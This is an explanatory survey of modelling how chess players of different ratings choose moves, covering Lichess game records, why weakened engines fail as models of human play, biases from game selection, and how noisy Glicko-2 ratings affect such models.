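# Modelling how people of different skill play, from online game records

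## What is being modelled, and why weakened engines will not do

Human move prediction means estimating how likely a person of a given skill is to choose each available move in a game position. Most of the work is on chess, because chess websites have kept billions of games along with a measure of each player's skill. Researchers have done similar work on a smaller scale for Go and for Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

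Ordinary chess programs aim to find the best move, and by 2005 they had overtaken every human player at it. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, instead tried to predict the move a person at a particular level will make in a position, good or bad. Chess suited this purpose because its players range from complete beginners to the world champion, and because the records preserve each decision along with the position in which it was made.

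A program that can do this makes a better sparring partner than one that never errs. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, also mention coaching tools, which show learners the kind of move a player at their level would make, and systems that flag games too strong to be human. Researchers also use such programs in place of people. In *ChessArena* (2025) one is the human baseline for language models that play chess, and in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) one replaces the human in a human-machine team.

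### Records, engines and ratings

Most of the data comes from Lichess, a free website that publishes the rated games its users play. By June 2026 the collection held 7.95 billion games of standard chess, and players were adding about 90 million a month. Each record includes the players' names and ratings, the time allowed, the result, how the game ended and every move. Records since April 2017 also include the time left on the clock after each move. About 6% of the games include a computer's evaluation of the position after each move.

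In one sample record on the download page, White, rated 2100, faces an opponent rated 2000. On move 11 White puts a knight on d2, leaving 14 seconds on the clock, and the evaluation drops from −0.12 to −3.15 (negative numbers favour Black). A move later Black loses nearly all of that gain. On move 13, with two seconds left, White makes another large mistake, then runs out of time and loses.

The evaluations come from Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that chooses moves by calculation). It tries the legal moves, the replies to them, and so on down to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best replies. Depth counts half-moves (one move by one player), so finding a forced mate in five takes a depth of nine. A complete search becomes unmanageable at a depth of eight or ten, so Stockfish drops most branches early and follows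 a few well past the stated depth.

Engines score positions in pawns or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. Centipawn loss measures how much worse a move is than the engine's best one, so the knight move above has a centipawn loss of 303. The Stockfish project now ties the unit to winning chances, and it no longer has much to do with counting pieces. An advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong engine.

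A blunder is a large mistake. Stockfish does not label blunders, but websites do, each by its own rule. McIlroy-Young and colleagues converted each evaluation into a chance of winning, based on how often the people in their data won from positions with that evaluation. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the mover's chance by 10 percentage points or more. The conversion matters because losing 300 centipawns can decide a level game but makes almost no difference to a player who is already a queen ahead.

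A rating is a number that a website computes from a player's results against other rated players. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. In the Elo system, from which most others descend, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a 200-point advantage, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. White in the sample game had a 100-point advantage and an expected score of 0.64, and lost anyway. Two hundred points is a lot. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that few teams in the National Basketball Association ever win three games in four, and that some pairs of players on Lichess stand 13 such steps apart.

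The formula uses only the difference d. If Lichess added 500 points to every player's rating, no prediction would change, so a rating has meaning only within its rating pool, the set of players who play one another. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2 and keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. In 2020 the average was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Ratings are an imperfect measure of skill, but they cover the whole range of players and are recorded with every game.

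### The task

Write s for the position, r for the rating of the player to move and r′ for the opponent's rating. The task is to estimate

p(m | s, r, r′)

for every legal move m, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A function that assigns such probabilities is a policy, and a human policy assigns the probabilities with which people actually play the moves. Suppose 1,000 players rated 1500 reached the same position, and 620 of them captured a pawn, 250 retreated a bishop and the rest scattered over other moves. The right policy for that position and rating gives the capture 0.62 and the retreat 0.25.

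Researchers cannot find these probabilities by counting, because almost every position beyond the opening occurs only once. Microsoft Research notes that after four moves by each player there are already hundreds of billions of possible positions. A model therefore has to generalise from similar positions. The usual method is behavioural cloning, in which researchers show a neural network recorded positions and adjust it to give a higher probability to the move the person played. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log p(m | s, r, r′) over the recorded moves, an objective that does not reward winning.

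The most common test is move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which the model's most probable move is the move the person played. Even a perfect model would score well below 100%, because players of the same rating choose different moves, and one player may choose differently on another day. In the invented position above, it would predict the capture and be wrong 38% of the time. A score that sounds low can therefore be good. The model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) matches 57.1% of moves in blitz games, which its developers present as the best result so far.

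Matching moves is only part of playing like a person. A model's mistakes should be about as large as people's and come in the same situations. Dziwniel and Lu found that people lose about 60 centipawns a move while more than half their time remains, and 136 once less than 5% remains. The average move takes 4.5 seconds in the first case and 1.2 seconds in the second. People also resign lost games, which engines have no reason to do. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, therefore count thinking time and resignation as part of human play. They also require skill calibration, meaning that the program should win about half its games against players of any level.

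Results are the easiest of these to arrange, and a program can get them right while getting everything else wrong.

### Weakening an engine

The obvious shortcut is to weaken a strong engine until it loses as often as a person of the desired level. Websites have done this for years so that their users can win some games. Researchers have done it too. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses engines of several strengths as the benchmark for human decisions.

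One way to weaken an engine is to limit its search depth. Another is to use Stockfish's own strength setting, which takes a target rating. With this setting, Stockfish scores several candidate moves with a shallow search, then applies a random bias that can favour a weaker one (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026, *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*). Each Lichess computer level combines a skill setting with a depth limit, according to a reply on the Lichess forum.

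Players have long complained about weakened engines. One complaint, in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), is that the engine gives away a piece early and then plays like a grandmaster for the rest of the game.

To test this complaint, McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted Lichess games into bands 100 rating points wide, from 1100 to 1900, keeping only games in which both players fell in the same band. They drew 10,000 games per band and dropped the opening moves and the moves made with under 30 seconds left, which gave them about 500,000 positions per band. They ran 15 versions of Stockfish on these positions, with depth limits from 1 to 15, and counted how often each version chose the move the person had played.

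They did the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela starts from random moves and improves by playing against itself, so the networks saved during training form a series from very weak to superhuman. They used eight of these networks, which Leela's developers rate on an internal scale unrelated to Lichess ratings.

If weakened engines played like people of a given skill, the version suited to 1300-rated players would match their moves best and do worse on both stronger and weaker players. Stronger versions would be most accurate at higher ratings. The table gives the rating band in which selected versions were most accurate.

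| Engine version | Band it matched best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, internal rating 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, internal rating 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela, internal rating 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, internal rating 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

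Stockfish matched people's moves 33 to 41% of the time, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. At depth 15, the gap between 1900-rated and 1100-rated players was about 5 percentage points. Depths 11, 13 and 15 scored almost the same despite differing a good deal in strength. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version available was the best predictor at almost every rating.

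Leela matched up to 46% of players' moves, but the accuracy of each network barely changed with the players' rating. The network with internal rating 2700 matched 40% of moves whether the player was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weaker networks did slightly better on the lowest band, but their accuracy was low.

The flatness may not hold for Leela in general. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison four years later with three groups of players: skilled, advanced and master. Leela's strongest network went from 40.0% on the skilled group to 47.8% on the masters, and a much weaker one rose just as steeply. Their weaker networks also scored far higher than networks with similar labels had in 2020, which suggests that the two teams did not run the same networks in the same way. Stockfish again rose with skill, from 36.9% to 44.6% at depth 15. Every version of both engines in the repeat did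 best on the masters.

### Why equal results do not imply equal decisions

A rating summarises many games in one number, while a player's policy in a single position with 30 legal moves has 29 probabilities that can vary freely. Very different policies can therefore earn the same rating. For example, two players might each lose an average of 60 centipawns a move over ten moves, one by losing 60 every time and the other by playing nine perfect moves and losing 600 on the tenth. Their results might well be similar, but a student who trained against the second would mostly learn to wait for the blunder.

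A weakened engine and a human player could make mistakes of the same size and number but in different positions. An engine that searches five half-moves deep will hardly ever miss a mate in two, which takes three half-moves. An 1100-rated player will often miss it, but will also follow familiar plans that run well beyond the engine's search depth. Limiting depth therefore doesn't reproduce human weakness, because it removes long calculation and leaves short calculation nearly intact.

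This probably also accounts for Stockfish's rising curves. Its moves are mostly sound at any depth, and stronger players play more sound moves, so they match its choices more often. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a model of human play Stockfish's scores for the 16 most likely moves. This reduced the model's negative log-likelihood, the training loss, by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for 2900 to 3000 and 22% above 3000. The gains below 2800 were under 1%, but they are weak evidence because Carlson supplied engine scores there only for the slower games, a small minority.

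Stockfish's strength setting may not deliver equal results either. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a paper on cheating, equates a setting of 1500 with a human player somewhat past the beginner stage. To check whether such settings form a scale at all, Flick and colleagues played them against one another at 10 milliseconds a move. The 2000 setting won all 200 games against the lowest setting, 1350. The 2500 setting, supposedly much stronger, lost 18 of its 400 games against the same opponent and drew 13. By the expected-score formula, a player with a 1,150-point advantage should drop about half a point in 400 games, but the 2500 setting dropped 24.5. More thinking time might change the figures, but the settings are not ratings in the sense used for people.

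The evidence on whether the random bias produces human-looking errors is weaker than it seems. Flick and colleagues state that it does not, but the 2020 experiment they cite limited depth and added no noise.

Weak players' mistakes are partly predictable, so adding random moves to a strong engine does not model them accurately. The Stockfish curves alone cannot establish this, because Stockfish would also match weaker players less often if they were just strong players who made random moves more often. But in that case no other predictor could do better than Stockfish, since nobody can foresee a random move. Stockfish at depth 15 matched about 36% of the moves of 1100-rated players, while a network that McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained on the games of such players, one of a family called Maia, matched just over 50%. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that when people made their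 very worst mistakes, the networks predicted the exact wrong move about a quarter of the time.

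## Choosing the games, and what the selection leaves out

A network trained by behavioural cloning learns only from the games its developers give it. If they leave out the moves that 1500-rated players make in a hurry, it will imitate only those players' unhurried play. No team trains on all 7.95 billion Lichess games, and teams have selected their games quite differently.

### The usual choices

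All the chess models discussed here were trained on Lichess games. Riedl and Bogert (2024) note in *Who Benefits from AI?*, a study of how players use engine analysis, that Lichess is a nonprofit that offers every feature for free, while competitors such as Chess.com charge for such analysis. However, Lichess users are one population, and we cannot tell from their records alone how they differ from players elsewhere.

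Lichess has grown so fast that the choice of years matters. Players finished 10.7 million rated games in January 2017 and 44 million in December 2019, so a random draw from that period would consist mostly of later games. For each rating band, McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore drew 4 million games from each of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and kept December 2019 for testing. The data for some months also have faults, which Lichess lists on its download page. Many engine evaluations from December 2016 may be wrong, and so may many evaluations of opening moves from July and August 2020. In June 2020 and before March 2016, some players could play themselves in rated games.

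Researchers also select games by speed. Lichess classifies a game by its estimated length, which is the starting time in seconds plus 40 times the increment (the seconds a player gains with each move). A three-minute game with a two-second increment has an estimated length of 180 + 80 = 260 seconds, so it is blitz. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out bullet games because players at that speed often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, left out both bullet and blitz for similar reasons and trained on 117 million rapid games from 2024. Tang and colleagues also used only rapid games. Zhang and colleagues used only blitz, as did Monroe and colleagues.

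Both approaches are reasonable, since they model different activities. Using a single speed also makes sense, because a 1500 rating in blitz and a 1500 rating in rapid are different measurements, but it discards a lot of data. In Dziwniel and Lu's test set, which covers ratings from 1200 to 2500 and keeps the natural mix of speeds, 49% of positions come from blitz, 38% from bullet and 13% from rapid.

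Researchers usually drop the first five moves by each player. People play many of these from memory, and there are a limited number of ways to begin a game, so including them would raise a model's accuracy without showing much about how it predicts decisions. Zhang and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues drop them only when testing. Keeping them in training lets a program learn openings, which it needs to play whole games.

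Moves made with under 30 seconds left are a harder case. McIlroy-Young and colleagues regarded them as close to random. In testing, they dropped moves by a player with under 30 seconds left, and in training they cut everything after either player first fell below that limit. Monroe and colleagues cut their training games in the same way, while Zhang and colleagues trained on these moves and left them out only in testing. Thirty seconds is a twentieth of a ten-minute game but a sixth of a three-minute game, so the same rule removes far more of a blitz game than of a rapid one. Dziwniel and Lu included these moves and gave the model the time left on the clock, and its predictions improved most in those positions.

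The filters described in a paper may not match the data exactly. According to *UniMaia* (2026), the public test set from the 2020 study covers a wider range of ratings than that study describes and contains a few moves made in time trouble.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained only on games between players in the same 100-point rating band. This makes each band's training set easy to interpret, but it removes every game in which a weak player faces a strong one. A player may be more cautious against a stronger opponent or more aggressive against a weaker one, and a model trained only on equal pairings cannot learn either habit. Tang and colleagues therefore included uneven games, and over-sampled them because they are relatively rare.

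Most teams balance their training games across ratings, because most games involve players near the middle of the scale, and a network that minimises its average loss over all games will mainly fit those players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues avoided the problem by training nine separate networks on 12 million games each. Zhang and colleagues trained their model, ALLIE, on blitz games from 2022, which they cut down until each 100-point band held roughly the same number. That left 91 million games. Lichess lists about 1.09 billion rated games for that year, counting all speeds. Zhang and colleagues found that the supply of human games limited ALLIE more than the size of the network did, so the discarded games were a loss.

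Monroe and colleagues, who trained the model Maia-3, read the records in chunks of 20,000 games. They sorted each game by the average of the two players' ratings into one of 22 bins, 20 of them 100 points wide between 600 and 2600 and one at each end for everyone else. They took up to ten games per bin from each chunk, so a chunk supplied at most 220 games, or 1.1%. Because of the averaging, a game between a 1000-rated and a 2000-rated player goes into the 1500 bin, although neither player is close to that rating. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, balanced positions rather than games, sampling 256 million so that the players' blitz ratings spread evenly from 400 to 2800.

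| Choice | Maia (2020) | ALLIE | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to 2019 | 2022 | January 2023 to July 2025 |
| Speed | Blitz and slower | Blitz | Blitz |
| Opening moves | Dropped in tests, apparently also in training | Dropped in tests only | Dropped in tests only |
| Moves in time trouble | Dropped | Dropped in tests only | Dropped |
| Pairings | Same 100-point band | Any | Any |
| Balancing | 12 million games for each of nine bands, 1100 to 1900 | Roughly equal numbers per 100 points | Up to ten games per bin from every 20,000 |

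Because papers select games so differently, their accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from the same test positions. Monroe and colleagues therefore tested Maia-3 on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used. That set has few positions at the lowest and highest ratings. Only 205 come from games rated above 2850, too few to measure accuracy to within 7 percentage points. To compare skill levels, Monroe and colleagues added games from August and September 2025.

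### What a filter does to the probabilities

The aim is to estimate how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each move in a position. A model trained on selected games estimates something slightly different, namely how likely the move is among the moves that survived the selection. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(move | position, rating, kept) = P(move | position, rating) × P(kept | move, position, rating) / P(kept | position, rating)

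The fraction at the end is the survival rate of one move divided by the survival rate of all moves that players of that rating made in that position. If the filter doesn't depend, directly or indirectly, on which move the player chose, the fraction is 1 and the selection doesn't bias the model, however much data it discards. If blunders survive more often than good moves, the fraction is above 1 for blunders and the model will blunder too often.

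A standard way to correct for filtering is to weight each kept move by 1 / P(kept | move, position, rating), so that a move with a 10% chance of being kept counts ten times. This works only if the researcher knows that probability and it is above zero, because a move that the filter always removes never appears in the data.

Evening out the ratings passes this test. Whether a game is kept depends on the players' ratings, which the model has as inputs, so the fraction is 1 even for Maia-3 with its 1.1%. Evening out does change any figure averaged over the whole data set, which then describes an average rating band instead of an average game on the site. Weighting each band by its share of games on the site restores the average over games.

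Keeping only games between players in the same rating band also leaves the move probabilities unchanged for evenly matched players. But it removes every uneven game, so no weighting of the remaining games can recover how a 1200-rated player handles a 1900-rated opponent. Likewise, weighting can't recover how people play openings if the model never trains on opening moves.

Dropping moves made in time trouble distorts the probabilities a model learns. Players with ten seconds left choose different moves from players with five minutes left, and most models do not have the clock as an input. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the 1500-rated players who reach some endgame have under 30 seconds, and that they blunder 12% of the time while the others blunder 5% of the time. The true blunder rate is 6.4%, but the model learns 5%, which is right for players with time to think and too low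 for the rest. The distortion is probably largest in endgames, when clocks tend to be low. Reweighting the remaining moves cannot correct it if the filter removed every hurried move.

Filtering by speed works the same way. A model trained on rapid games gives the right probabilities for rapid games, and it misleads only someone who assumes they describe how 1500-rated players play in general.

### Games with engine evaluations

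The clearest case of a selection that depends on the moves is the subset of games with Stockfish evaluations, which made up about 10% of Lichess games in the 2020 study. These games are convenient for studying mistakes because the evaluations have already been computed, but they are in the subset because someone requested the analysis.

Here is how that could distort a blunder rate, with invented numbers. Say that 6% of all moves are blunders, and that a move ends up in an analysed game 15% of the time if it was a blunder and 9% of the time if it was not. The share of all moves that end up in the subset is

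0.06 × 0.15 + 0.94 × 0.09 = 0.0936

and the share of those that are blunders is 0.009 / 0.0936, or 9.6%. Someone who measured the blunder rate on analysed games would overstate it by more than half. If the researcher knew the two rates, weighting blunders by 1/0.15 and other moves by 1/0.09 would bring the figure back to 6%.

Riedl and Bogert found that people who played rated games against bots on Lichess requested analysis after 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. The analysed games were also played somewhat more accurately (a correlation of 0.12). The study used games against bots because Lichess shows whether a game has an analysis but not who requested it, and in these games it was almost certainly the human. The sample had 403,010 games by 52,251 people against 129 bots, counting games up to each player's fiftieth.

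That would push the error the other way. As an invented example, say players blundered on 8% of moves in lost games and 4% in won games, with equal numbers of each. The true rate would again be 6%, but with these request rates the analysed subset would give 5.4%.

It is unclear whether the finding carries over to games between two people, where either player can request an analysis. If winners asked 21% of the time and losers 11%, independently of each other, about 30% of decisive games would have an analysis. That is three times the share in the 2020 study, so people who practise against bots evidently ask more often than other players, and they may ask for different reasons. The direction of the bias in ordinary games is therefore unknown, and anyone who reweights the subset has to guess the weights.

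In the same data, players rated about 300 points higher had 23% higher odds of requesting analysis after a loss, but almost the same odds after a win. Strong players' bad games are therefore more likely to be in the subset than weak players', so a chart of blunders against rating based on analysed games could show the wrong trend as well as the wrong overall blunder rate.

This matters more for some models than for others. Maia's move predictors did not depend on the evaluations, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues did use analysed games to train a separate network that predicts whether the next move will be a blunder. They took games from April 2017 to September 2019 and removed most of the ordinary moves, leaving 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. Half of each training batch consisted of blunders. They deliberately added this second selection to the players' own, because a network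 trained on few blunders can score well by never predicting any.

The deliberate part of the selection is easy to undo by multiplying the network's odds of a blunder by the odds of a blunder in the data before balancing. If the network gives a probability of 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1. With the invented figures above, the blunder rate in analysed games is 9.6%, so the corrected probability for an analysed game is about 30%. Correcting for the players' selection as well lowers it to about 20%, but that is possible here only because the example supplies the rates.

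A better remedy is to run the engine on games chosen at random or by a rule the researcher controls, because the survival rates are then known and the weights are exact. This takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Riedl and Bogert ran Stockfish on all 70 million moves in their collection, and Dziwniel and Lu scored 329,000 positions, which they balanced by skill and time pressure.

### Who is in the records, and how often

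Lichess records leave out people who never play there, such as club players who play only over the board. Weighting the games can't correct for this, because these players have no games to weight. The records also don't give players' age, country or history of play elsewhere, so researchers can't compare them with a survey of chess players in general to find out how much the omission matters.

Other players appear too often. In the bot study, 5% of players had more than 50 games, yet when Riedl and Bogert kept only each player's first 50 games, the data shrank from 1,054,640 games to 403,010. If this limit accounts for the whole drop, those 5% had played about three quarters of all the games. Games between people may be spread more evenly across players, but a few regulars surely still contribute far more than their share.

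Suppose that at some rating 5% of the players account for three quarters of the games, and that these regulars play a certain gambit 40% of the time, while everyone else plays it 10% of the time. A model trained on all the games would give the gambit a probability of 32.5%, although the average player at that rating plays it 11.5% of the time. The model's figure is right for simulating the next stranger someone meets on Lichess, who is probably a regular, but it is almost three times too high for a claim about what people at that rating know or tend to do.

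Researchers can correct this bias because each record identifies both players. They can weight a player's moves by one over that player's number of games, or cap the number of games per player, as Riedl and Bogert did. The selection methods described above balance the games by rating, and in one case also by speed, but not by player.

Beginners who quit present both problems. Weighting by player would make the record of someone who leaves after six games count for more, but it would still contain only six games, with a rating that has hardly settled. The low bands therefore consist largely of people who kept playing while staying weak, and they may well differ from people who improve or quit. When developers raise the share of low-rated games to match the other bands, they mostly add games by these persistent weak players.

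Slow games are scarce on Lichess, which is why Tarun Kumar S left classical games out, while Dziwniel and Lu limited them to about 5% of their balanced set. Giving the few that exist more weight would not add information, and estimates based on them would stay noisy. Lichess also publishes games relayed from tournaments. In its sample game, from a 2025 New Zealand championship, White spent about 18 minutes on the twelfth move, whereas the two players in a five-minute blitz game start with ten minutes between them. A model trained only on blitz has no examples of what people find when they can think for that long. The tournament collection could supply some, and almost all its games have engine evaluations, which removes the selection effect of relying on people to request them, but its players are unlikely to represent all levels.

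### Engine users, second accounts and deliberate losing

The records may also include moves that were not played by a person of the stated rating.

Developers can easily remove all bot games, because Lichess tags bot accounts in its records. This is worth doing because models of human play have themselves played on the site. Three of the Maia networks have had accounts there, and Zhang and colleagues tested versions of ALLIE, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against people. A developer who left these games in would be training a new model partly on the output of older ones, although the effect would be small among billions of games.

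Players who secretly consult an engine are not tagged. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe the database as "virtually entirely composed of genuine human games" because Lichess is known for strong measures against cheating, but they give no figure. Their claim may well be true of the whole collection without being true of every part. If one account in a thousand used an engine, and all of these won their way into the top 1% of ratings, then 99.9% of all accounts would be genuine but only 90% of those in the top 1%. Balancing the ratings makes this problem worse because it gives the top bands more weight than they would naturally have.

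The harm done by engine users in the training data depends on what the model is for. Suppose they supply 1% of the moves at some rating and always play the engine's choice. If genuine players choose a strong engine move half the time, its probability in the model rises only from 0.500 to 0.505, and move-matching accuracy barely changes. But if genuine players find a deep engine move once in a thousand times, the model gives it a probability of about 0.011, which is eleven times too high. Cheat detection relies on these small probabilities, so a tool trained on this data would underestimate how unusual such moves are.

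Second accounts and deliberate losing give real players the wrong rating. A strong player who opens a new account starts near the middle of the scale, so their expert moves are recorded under a middling rating until it catches up. Players who lose on purpose, to get easier opponents or to enter events with a rating limit, make absurd moves under a high rating in the games they throw, then good moves under a low rating in the games that follow. The band rule doesn't prevent these errors, because it compares the recorded ratings.

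Reweighting cannot repair any of this by itself. The formula assumes that a player of the stated rating made every move, kept or dropped, so the weights would also need the probability that this is true of each game. Deleting games that look suspicious is a form of selection on the moves. Genuine players sometimes play far above or below their usual level. If a filter removes the best and worst games in each band, very good and very bad moves are less likely to be kept, and the model becomes more consistent than people are. Removing whole accounts that Lichess has closed for cheating is safer, because one brilliant game would not exclude a player, but it leaves in the cheats the site has not caught.

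## Using ratings as the measure of skill

Even an honestly earned rating is only an estimate of skill. The same player could have a very different rating against other opponents, at another speed or in another year. Models that use ratings as labels have the same problem, because a model asked for 1500-rated play imitates whoever had that rating in its training games.

### How Lichess computes a rating

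The statistician Mark Glickman designed Glicko-2, the system Lichess uses, to improve on Elo. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) writes that Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats every rating as equally precise. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a Lichess blog post, quotes one of his examples, in which two players are both rated 1700. One has just returned after many years away and beats the other, who plays every weekend. The American federation's version of Elo would raise the winner's rating and lower the loser's by 16 points each, although the result is much better evidence of the returning player's skill than of the other's.

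Glicko-2 gives each player a rating, a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard error of the rating, and a volatility, which measures how erratic the player's results are. The 95% confidence interval for a player's strength extends two RDs either side of the rating, so a player rated 1850 with an RD of 50 is probably between 1750 and 1950. A run of surprising results raises the volatility and therefore the RD, which lets the rating adjust faster when a player suddenly improves.

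Volatility aside, one game changes a player's rating by

change = q·g·(S − E) / (1/RD² + q²·g²·E·(1 − E))

where S is the result (1, ½ or 0), q is a constant of about 0.00576, and E is the expected score, with the rating difference multiplied by g. The factor g depends on the opponent's deviation, RD′:

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²·RD′²/π²)

It equals 1 if the opponent's rating is exact, and it falls as that rating becomes less certain.

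According to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a new player starts at 1500 ± 1000, which is a deviation of 500. If a newcomer beats a regular player who is also rated 1500 but has a deviation of 45, the formula raises the newcomer's rating by about 235 points and lowers the regular's by about 3. If two such regulars play each other, each rating moves by about 6. These figures are close to those in a forum thread, *why did i lose 20 points in one game close rated*, where a user with a deviation of 45 reports gaining 6 points for beating an established player and 4 for beating a newcomer.

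Glickman designed his system to rate games in batches, but Lichess updates ratings after every game. According to the blog post, it therefore does not compute volatility as he specified, and it sets an artificial floor under the deviation. Lichess also departs from his design by awarding more points for results with the black pieces. The deviation grows while a player is inactive. Once it exceeds 110, which can happen after about a year away, Lichess marks the rating as provisional. A place on the leaderboards for standard chess requires at least 30 games and a deviation below 75.

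In 2020, the mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. *UniMaia* puts the median in rapid near 1400 by early 2026, with most active players between about 900 and 1900. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* puts the median close to 1500 and reports no significant change over time. Both could be right, because each format has its own ratings. Lichess also lowered the minimum rating to 600 in 2019 and to 400 in 2023, so some players rated 600 in a 2022 game, the year of ALLIE's training data (Zhang and colleagues), would have a lower rating today.

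### Noise

Suppose that true skill on some site has a standard deviation of 300 points, and that ratings miss it by random errors with a standard deviation of 100. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in skill:

300² / (300² + 100²) = 0.9

The best guess of a player's skill is then the mean plus 0.9 times the difference between the player's rating and the mean. If someone is rated 600 points above the mean, their skill is probably about 540 points above it, and the other 60 points are luck. This regression to the mean happens because more players have skill a little below that rating than a little above it, so more of the players with that rating got there by good luck than by bad.

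The figure of 300 is roughly realistic. Combined with errors of 100, it gives ratings a standard deviation of 316. If Lichess ratings followed a bell curve, the 2020 percentages would imply a standard deviation between 320 and 370.

The table works out the consequences for several sizes of error. The last column covers a 100-point band next to the mean.

| Standard deviation of the error | Reliability | Likely skill of a player rated 600 above the mean | Players in the band whose true skill is in it |
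|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (the regular player above) | 0.98 | 587 above | 65% |
| 75 (the leaderboard limit) | 0.94 | 565 above | 48% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 540 above | 39% |
| 110 (the provisional limit) | 0.88 | 529 above | 36% |

Even in the best case, a third of the players in a 100-point band belong in another band, usually a neighbouring one. A network trained on such a band learns a blend of several skill levels, so networks for neighbouring bands will differ less than players at those levels do. The first row probably fits most recorded games best, because regular players play most of them. But that row relies on Lichess's rating deviation being accurate, and the real errors could be larger.

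Very high ratings also tend to overstate skill, and very low ones tend to understate it. With errors of 100 points, more than half of the players rated 600 to 700 above the mean belong below that band, and many players in the lowest bands belong higher. Balancing the training games across ratings, as Monroe and colleagues did, gives these mislabelled bands more influence.

How much luck in the ratings matters depends on what the model is for. A model meant to imitate whoever is rated 2100 on Lichess today needs no correction, because that group includes players who reached 2100 partly by luck. But a coach who uses the model to show a student how a solid 2100 player plays will be showing them slightly weaker play.

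Some rating errors are systematic. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026), which proposes a faster-reacting version of Elo, reports that an ordinary Elo rating lags behind a player who is improving quickly, and that the two versions converge once the player's skill settles. So while beginners who study hard keep improving, their moves go into the data under ratings that are too low.

Leaving out games played before a new player's rating settles need not remove much data, because ratings settle quickly. *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020) reports that players on the Online Go Server (OGS), which uses Glicko-2, needed 6.4 games on average to leave provisional status and 12 to bring their rating deviation below 120. OGS also recalculated past ratings when it changed its method that year, so the rating attached to an old game can depend on when someone downloaded the record.

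### Formats, sites and opponents

Even within Lichess, the same rating can mean different things in different formats. A rating of 2200 put a player in the 98th percentile in rapid, the 96th in blitz and the 93rd in bullet, according to a forum post, *Rating/Percentile distribution of different time controls*. The grandmasters selected for *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) averaged 3055 in bullet and 2854 in blitz. The bullet scale runs higher at the top, so this gap doesn't mean that grandmasters play better with one minute on the clock than with three. Formats also combine different time controls, since a three-minute game with no increment and a five-minute game with a three-second increment count towards the same blitz rating.

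The differences between sites are larger. Chess.com uses Glicko-1, the predecessor of Lichess's system, and lets new players choose their own starting rating. *Converting Chess.com to Lichess Ratings*, another post on Lichess, used Stockfish at the same depth to analyse more than 75,000 ten-minute games from the two sites. For each site, it related players' ratings to how closely their moves matched the engine's choices. It then paired the Chess.com and Lichess ratings at which the match was equally close. Lichess ratings were 300 to 400 points higher at the low end, and the gap almost vanished near 2500.

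A reader replying to *Converting Chess.com to Lichess Ratings* pointed out that many people take one of their accounts more seriously, and that the rating of someone who rarely plays ten-minute games may reflect their strength at other speeds. The reader also complained that the author had not shown how reliable the link between accuracy and rating was. These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the existence of a gap between the two sites' ratings, which Lichess acknowledges.

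Over-the-board chess has its own rating pools, and a single federation can contain several. In *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, Ghita uses the 2021 to 2025 rating lists of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, to argue that a 2000 rating in Europe could be equivalent to 1700 in Asia. The article advertises his book, and 300 points is a very large gap, but ratings on two continents could plausibly diverge if their players rarely meet, because few results would link the ratings.

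The same thing can happen between people and bots on one website. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations and had it play blitz on Lichess without any search. It earned a rating of 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played only bots. Within a single pool, a player rated 596 points above an opponent would expect to score 97%.

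Comparing ratings earned against people with ratings earned against bots leads to false conclusions. The version of Stockfish that supplied the network's training data was rated 2713 against bots, which is lower than the network's rating against people. But when the programs played one another in a tournament, the network finished about 410 points behind Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations, which they did not test, for their network's higher rating against people than against bots. People tend to resign hopeless positions, while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a won game. Most people rarely play bots, so the two sets of ratings may be on different scales. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Only the difference in scales would be a fault in the ratings. The other two explanations would mean that the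 network does perform better against people, so no single rating could describe it.

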